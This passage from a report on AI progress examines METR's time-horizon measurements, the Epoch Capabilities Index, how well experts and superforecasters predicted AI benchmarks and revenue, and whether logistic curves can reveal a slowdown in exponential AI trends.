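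The human times may be too long or too short. METR says they are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. But the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, which could make the average too short if those people were also the fastest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the times humans take to complete tasks as uncertain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the human times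 for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short ones, and the true growth would be faster than METR's trend line.

Another weakness is that few tasks determine a given model's result. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and the original set had only 14 tasks in that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The topics of those tasks were public, so an AI company could raise its model's horizon by training on the relevant skills, perhaps without meaning to.

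### The 16-hour limit

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can find the 50% point only if the model can do some of the tasks and not others. By May, METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do.

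Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The longest take about 30 hours. When a model solves most of these long tasks, its fitted success curve crosses 50% at a length where METR has few tasks or none, so the crossing point depends mainly on a slope estimated from shorter tasks. The task set therefore puts a practical limit on the time horizon, although a time horizon has no maximum in principle.

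The limit is less of a problem at higher success rates. Responding to claims that Mythos had "broken" the chart, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room at 80%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon for Mythos at about 4 hours.

Longer tasks would raise the limit, but timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. A commenter on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* also expects longer tasks to be less valid, because most jobs that take a person 16 hours or more aren't fully self-contained.

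METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, though, while the best models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

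### Do equal ratios mean equal progress?

METR's regression assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian checked this assumption with METR's own results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), shared by all the systems. The curve can be steep in some places and flat in others but can't go down. One version of the model also estimates a separate difficulty for every task, since two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI.

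The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so METR's 30-minute tasks are, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than its 2-minute ones. Elsewhere, the curve is close to a straight line. To test whether the curve was better than a straight line, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out groups of tasks, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the missing results. Both of their models had better average scores than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy.

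Tasks of 4 to 15 minutes are about equally hard, so a small gain in ability is enough to move an AI's time horizon across most of that range. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon would have fairly similar success rates on tasks of any length. On METR's chart, the two are almost two doublings apart, which looks about the same as going from 1 hour to 4, even though that takes a much larger improvement.

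This mostly affects systems from the GPT-4 era, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the curve and the straight line give almost the same results. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth that METR observed.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability, α, instead of its time horizon. After rescaling the abilities to fit the chart, they got values almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than their own horizon estimates were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks but only roughly right about the hours.

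Hours become a less reliable measure of difficulty beyond the longest tasks tested. Nobody has measured whether a 200-hour task is much harder for AI than a 100-hour one, and difficulty could level off again in that range or rise steeply. A forecast that AI will reach a horizon of several months therefore has two unknowns, the date and what such a horizon would mean.

### An index without a unit

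The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score per model. Like Nguyen and Fithian's models, it relies on item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate the test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty at the same time. Because it draws on so many tests, the ECI is broader than a time horizon, but its points, which aren't converted into hours, are harder to interpret.

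In a statistical model of this kind, the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. If we add 100 points to every ability and every difficulty, the gaps stay the same and so do all the predictions. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and an AI system with a score of 160 isn't twice as capable as one with a score of 80. For the same reason, percentage growth and doubling times are meaningless for the ECI.

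Comparing two rates of growth on the index makes sense. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Moving the scale's zero changes neither rate, and making each point smaller changes both by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 1.9. But the usefulness of Anthropic's models may not have grown 1.9 times as fast, because a point gained at the top of the scale may be worth more or less than one gained lower down.

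The same progress can be linear in index points and exponential in time horizons. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI measures 16.4 a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the index, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's rule of thumb is that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double about every 130 days. METR's figure for the 50% horizon since 2023 is almost the same, but the rule is too rough for the close match to mean much.

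The same model can still look different on the two measures. Many people saw Claude Mythos as a sudden leap because of its time horizon, but Marcus noted that it was close to the existing trend on the ECI.

### Messy work and other fields

METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear rules for success. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's account of how these differ from ordinary work. A program scores every task, which excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement. The AI doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and few tasks have heavy penalties for mistakes. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

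There is now some evidence from real work, and like METR's chart, it shows rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents inside the company completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Witkin therefore seems to go too far in concluding that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

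We can apply METR's formula to these four numbers as a rough check. If we treat every task in a range as having the length at the range's geometric midpoint, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. That is close to METR's pace since 2023, but both horizons are far shorter than the 16 hours or so that METR's chart had reached by May. The fit uses only two task lengths, so it could easily be wrong by a lot. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

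Naam uses an 80% success rate and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. By that standard, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Horizons at 50% and 80% success can grow at different rates if success on long tasks improves faster than reliability on short ones, but the two trends are very similar in METR's data.

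Benchmark time horizons are longer than those for real work partly because METR measures task length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to the task. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast, so an hour of work at OpenAI could correspond to as many as ten hours on METR's scale. Even after a full tenfold adjustment, the benchmark horizons would be three or four times as long as those for real work.

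A single horizon also doesn't show how much performance differs between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but at different levels. The ECI's wider coverage doesn't fully solve this problem. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration on three measures, but these were mostly about programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on them. It warned that other work may not have sped up in the same way.

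A time horizon may not make sense for some work, because it is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which the time people needed was a poor predictor of AI success at understanding videos, and research by Mertens and others that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If an AI is about as likely to succeed at a five-minute task as at a five-hour one, a tiny improvement could move the task length at which it succeeds half the time from minutes to hours.

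## How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked against results. Forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, but they have sometimes overestimated it on other measures. Company leaders have often promised more than AI could do by the dates they gave.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate change or nuclear weapons. The others were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

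By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to four AI results that later happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
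| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so they aren't separate tests. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the lowest probability the superforecasters gave to any of the four. So the superforecasters did badly even under the assumption most favorable to them. Under the same assumption, the experts' figures imply a chance of 8.6%, which could just be bad luck.

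Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors about AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

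Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

This result is weaker evidence for trend extrapolation than it appears. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about improbable events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A rule that always predicts more of the same does well on such questions, but that is little evidence that it would do well at predicting a quantity whose growth rate might change.

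### The expert panel

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public also take part.

In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

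A reader fairly objected in a comment under that article that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% is about two problems, so the experts were off by three problems. But later results make luck a less likely explanation. Benjamin Todd, a writer and member of the panel, gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53% in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

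The panel's next big miss was on METR's time horizons. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3.1 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

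The experts' forecast had the horizon growing from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, which is 1.2 doublings, or one every 216 days. METR's 50% horizon, which has grown at much the same pace as the one the experts forecast, doubled every 196 days over the long run and every 131 days since 2023. The experts were therefore forecasting growth close to the long-run trend, or a bit slower. The faster rate would have given nearly 6 hours by the end of the year.

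The panel has slightly raised its expectations. Panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is the "technology of the century" (like electricity). Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. LEAP defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If most panelists do agree before 2100, the median date is 2050, which implies a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). Interpolating between the panel's other percentiles suggests that the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

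### Forecasts by people who expect fast progress

The panel includes many sceptics, but a survey run by the AI Digest for 2025 had few. Its 421 respondents came mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
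|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
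| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores quite well, and much better than one would expect from the 2022 tournament. But one of their best results was partly an accident of timing, because some of them answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's 24% on FrontierMath had already passed the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards forecast much higher scores, which helped bring the overall median to 40%.

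The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch AI found that 87% of the benchmark's problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it tested, so a score of 88% would have required a single model to solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined.

In January 2026, Cotra, who came third in that survey, forecast a 24-hour time horizon. This implied a doubling every 155 days, which is between METR's two figures. An estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 soon made the forecast look too low. The estimate was very rough, but simpler evidence supported the same conclusion. As Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains, METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

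Todd's October 2026 review covers 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted that the 80% time horizon would reach 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9 hours, and in October that still seemed about right.

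AI revenue again beat nearly everyone's forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July. However, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out to be too high.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. This ranking is plausible but uncertain, because it relies on one person's selection of forecasts rather than a systematic test, and because superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did in the spring 2026 survey.

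### The Millennium Prize problems

Famous mathematics problems were harder to forecast because forecasters had no score to extrapolate. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

AI researchers forecast the latest date. In December 2024, the group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) adds that the analysis covered 1,580 people, only 10% of those invited had responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

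In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by certain dates. The median forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress. Todd recalls that Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

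The researchers' median date was 2054, which was wrong by 28 years. One early success doesn't by itself refute a median, since half the probability lies before it. But someone who gave even odds by 2054 is unlikely to have expected two problems to be solved within two years.

The prize rules make the panel's forecasts harder to judge. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so it can't accept the Navier–Stokes proof before September 2028. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed this rule and gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. "I can put my likelihood of that 2027 deadline almost to zero," Mayland said in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

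Mayland's 2% will therefore probably score very well, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. Todd calls a personal estimate of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off", but it may also score well if Todd was answering the panel's question. The 2030 question is a better test but still imperfect, because the Clay institute took seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture.

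Many respondents with low forecasts based them on the history of the prize. If we assume one solution every 25 years, the chance that anyone at all solves another problem is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The first two figures almost match the median expert's forecasts. That may be a coincidence, but medians this low imply that AI would do little to make solutions more frequent within five years. Mayland thought even this rate was too high, because most of the problems are much older than the prize.

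People with high forecasts more often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Others dismissed this as corporate publicity, and one expert quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis's timing was nearly right, although Todd's account of the September proof links to OpenAI, not DeepMind.

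Other forecasters with low estimates argued that Olympiad problems need only known techniques, while a Millennium problem needs new ideas. Todd had expected a similar gap between hard problems with known answers and original discoveries. The events of autumn 2026 are strong evidence against that argument, at least in mathematics.

A strictly worded question can produce a later predicted date even when forecasters agree about AI's ability. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters.

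Some people were too optimistic even about mathematics. *2025 in AI predictions* records Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The forecast was off by only about nine months.

### Where forecasters expected too much

Company leaders have often predicted advances too early. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would probably have an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer that year. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) pointed out that by late April his estimate had become 12 to 18 months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write up to 90% of code by the end of 2025. According to HNGN's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could make software engineers obsolete within 12 months* (2026), this came true at Anthropic, but estimates of the share at other software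 companies were between 25% and 40%.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions by public figures. But the site selects the loudest predictions, so this isn't a fair sample of what leaders have said. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders promised within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Their dates are therefore unreliable for planning a year ahead, but much closer than forecasts that miss by decades.

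The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a group that expected extremely rapid progress, overestimated the overall pace. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

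The best evidence against a general tendency to underestimate AI comes from an earlier tournament, which began in 2019 on the forecasting site Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and calculated how much of each forecast's probability lay below the true value. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and overall they were.

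Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and averaging obscured these opposite errors. They may have slightly overestimated economic indicators too. When a forecast was too high, it was often much too high, with the true value below its 10th percentile.

Prieto doubts that all these measures are informative about AI. Some questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT had much effect. Still, the pattern seems to have recurred when the AI Digest's forecasters underestimated Cybench scores and overestimated how worried the public would be.

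AI's effects on GDP and employment have stayed small, as most forecasters expected. Todd and most of the LEAP panel predicted no large effects by now. According to Klement's summary in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey expected that moderate AI progress would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. The lack of an economic boom matches these forecasts, so it doesn't show that forecasters overestimated AI's capabilities.

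### What explains the misses

Exponential growth bias, which makes people guess too low, does not explain these forecasts well. Respondents to the AI Digest survey who gave reasons for their revenue forecasts often assumed growth of two to three times a year, which is already exponential. Their starting figure was also out of date, but even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. They had allowed for compounding but chosen too low a rate, since revenue grew 4.8-fold. The bias also doesn't easily explain why forecasters overestimated carbon capture and computing power.

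The bias could more easily have affected the LEAP panel's forecasts of time horizons. Besides forecasting 2026, panelists predicted when a model would first reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

The superforecasters' forecast for 2026 implied a rise of 2 hours in a little over eight months. Exponential growth at that rate would pass eight hours in about September 2027, while a straight line would pass it in about July 2028. Their answer fits the straight line, so they may have confused exponential growth with linear growth, or they may have expected progress to slow down. The experts' answer is later than even a straight line through their own 2026 forecast, which would reach eight hours in the second half of 2028. Mistaking exponential growth for linear growth can't explain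 that. They must have expected a marked slowdown or answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent.

Todd attributes forecasts that were too low mainly to doubt about the recent speed-up. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible given the uncertainty. Cotra reasoned similarly, and the growth rates implied by Cotra's and the panel's forecasts support this explanation. That doubt can't explain the misses in the 2022 tournament, which took place before the speed-up.

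Todd also admits that he misread test scores. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%, rather than to a rise from 10% to 20%. The choice of scale matters a lot on FrontierMath, where the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise in percentage points for another nine months gives about 70%, but extending it in log-odds gives about 90%, which is close to the actual 94%.

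The log-odds method works less well if we start from o3's 24%, where both methods predict about 55% and are badly wrong. Misreading scores also can't explain why people underestimated revenue and time horizons, which have no maximum. The AI Digest's forecasters came close on most benchmarks, and several of them argued that scores rise fastest in the middle of an S-curve.

The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasts are. People who design forecasting surveys prefer new, hard benchmarks, because an old one with a score of 95% leaves little to predict. AI companies then have a strong incentive to improve on the popular ones. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. This could explain why forecasters underestimated benchmarks and overestimated other indicators in the same tournament. Revenue is the main exception, because companies can't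 raise it by training on a test set.

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. The median date for automating every occupation was 2098, though the two questions sound almost equivalent. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) describes a different problem in LEAP. The institute had reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what share of panelists would choose that description in 2030. Someone could expect 23% of the panel to choose it and still think rapid progress very unlikely.

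The existing forecasts can't fully separate these explanations, because so many of them came due during the same burst of progress. If AI progress speeds up once, dozens of forecasts will be too low at the same time, and counting them as independent mistakes would exaggerate how bad the forecasters are. A period of steady or slowing progress would be more informative, because if forecasters still guessed too low, the reason couldn't be that they had failed to expect a speed-up. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

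## When exponential growth slows down

No quantity can keep doubling forever, so every exponential trend in AI will slow down eventually. Forecasters disagree about when, and about whether past data can help to answer the question. The usual model of a slowdown is the logistic curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point and r is the initial growth rate. At t₀ the exponential term equals 1, so x is half of K.

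### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

Long before t₀, the term e^(−r(t − t₀)) is very large and the 1 next to it hardly matters. Without the 1, the formula becomes

x(t) ≈ K · e^(r(t − t₀)) = (K · e^(−r·t₀)) · e^(rt)

This is ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69/r. The ceiling K and the inflection date t₀ appear only inside the brackets, where they combine into a single starting value. If we double K and move t₀ later by one doubling time, the starting value stays the same, and so does the early part of the curve. We can therefore estimate the starting value from early data, but not K and t₀ separately. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

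The table compares an exponential with two logistic curves that start out almost identical to it but have ceilings of 64 and 1,024.

| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,024 | Ceiling of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 205 | 51 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 60 |

An exponential and two logistic curves that start out along it can be within about 25% of each other after four doubling times, even if one logistic curve's ceiling is 16 times the other's. At its inflection point, a logistic curve is still only a factor of two below the exponential it started on, which is within METR's margin of error for a single model such as Claude Opus 4.5.

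A change in the growth rate is easier to detect than a ceiling. The proportional growth rate of a logistic curve is r(1 − x/K), which falls to half its initial value at the inflection point, so the doubling time there should be twice as long as at the start. But in METR's data, the doubling time has become shorter. METR considers a logistic curve a poor fit mainly because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown.

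### A logistic curve with its bend in the past

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. METR had also tried a logistic curve in its original paper, but found an inflection point far in the future.

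One likely reason for the disagreement is that METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves. Suppose a curve misses GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 10%, or about 14 minutes, and GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes by 100%. The squared errors are about 188 and 16, so the 10% miss counts nearly 12 times as much as the 100% miss. On a logarithmic scale, the 100% miss would count far more.

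The fitted curve has a mean squared error of 27, so it typically misses by about 5 minutes. That is very accurate for GPT-5, but a curve that put GPT-4's horizon at zero would be only 4 minutes off. The early models therefore have almost no influence on the shape of the curve, and the fit depends on a handful of models from 2024 and 2025. METR's estimates for those models also have the largest errors in minutes, because its uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. Fitting raw hours would make more sense if METR's errors were about the same number of minutes for every model.

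Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a slowdown. They split a model's ability into two technologies, the base language model and the "reasoning" training that OpenAI introduced with o1 in late 2024. In simplified form, their formula is

horizon = base × (1 + reasoning)

where each technology follows its own logistic curve. They multiply the two because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. In their fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off.

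They also prove a more general result about the product of any number of logistic technologies with equal growth rates and evenly spaced inflection points. With four technologies, the product at first grows at four times the rate of a single one. The rate falls to roughly three times when the first technology levels off, then to two, one and zero. Growth continues until the last inflection point but slows at each one, so a steady exponential would need a supply of new technologies.

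The theorem doesn't explain why progress sped up. Epoch AI tested eight curves by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later models. Two separate straight lines on a logarithmic scale described METR's horizons best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. Ge and colleagues' fitted model can reproduce a jump, because it switches reasoning on only for models that have it. But none of Epoch AI's eight curves was logistic, so its test didn't compare the two explanations directly.

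Ge and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their analysis. They judged their curves on the same data they used to fit them, and their models have more parameters than METR's. They fitted the curves in different ways, so the errors aren't strictly comparable. They include only two technologies and haven't validated the assumption that the technologies' effects multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present their own model as an alternative to take seriously rather than as a forecast.

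The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still describes the goal as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are. The paper's evidence supports only this weaker claim, and its own inflection date is equally fragile.

### What later models showed

The ceiling of the single logistic curve can't be higher than about 5.2 hours. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, and GPT-5 came out two months after this curve's inflection point, with a horizon of 137 minutes. Even if all the error in the fit came from GPT-5, the curve would be at most 157 minutes at that date, so its ceiling would be less than twice that.

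METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper, and later estimated the model's time horizon at 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, which Lee notes was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

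These figures aren't fully comparable with the older ones, because METR's new task set raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 8 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts below this ceiling, at 5.3 hours, so that model alone doesn't rule out the curve, but the whole interval for Mythos is above it. Other choices in the analysis have smaller effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that capping task length at 8 hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10–15%.

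Mythos is much weaker evidence against the model with two technologies, because that model predicted nearly the same growth as METR until July 2026. Testing it requires later data, and Fithian notes that METR's original chart ended with Mythos in May. METR's November update and OpenAI's figures for its own agents still show rapid improvement, although Naam finds slower growth in OpenAI's figures than METR's trend predicts. This is evidence against a plateau, but it doesn't rule out slower growth.

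Another technology may also have arrived. Marcus attributes much of recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, rather than to larger models. If he is right, the two-technology model left out a third source of growth. Its authors had acknowledged that new breakthroughs could keep the exponential going.

### A default rule for trends nobody understands

In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), Scott Alexander accepts that all exponentials eventually level off. He argues that people often make the mistake of assuming this will happen at about the time they analyse the data, and uses the Pennsylvania forecast as his leading example.

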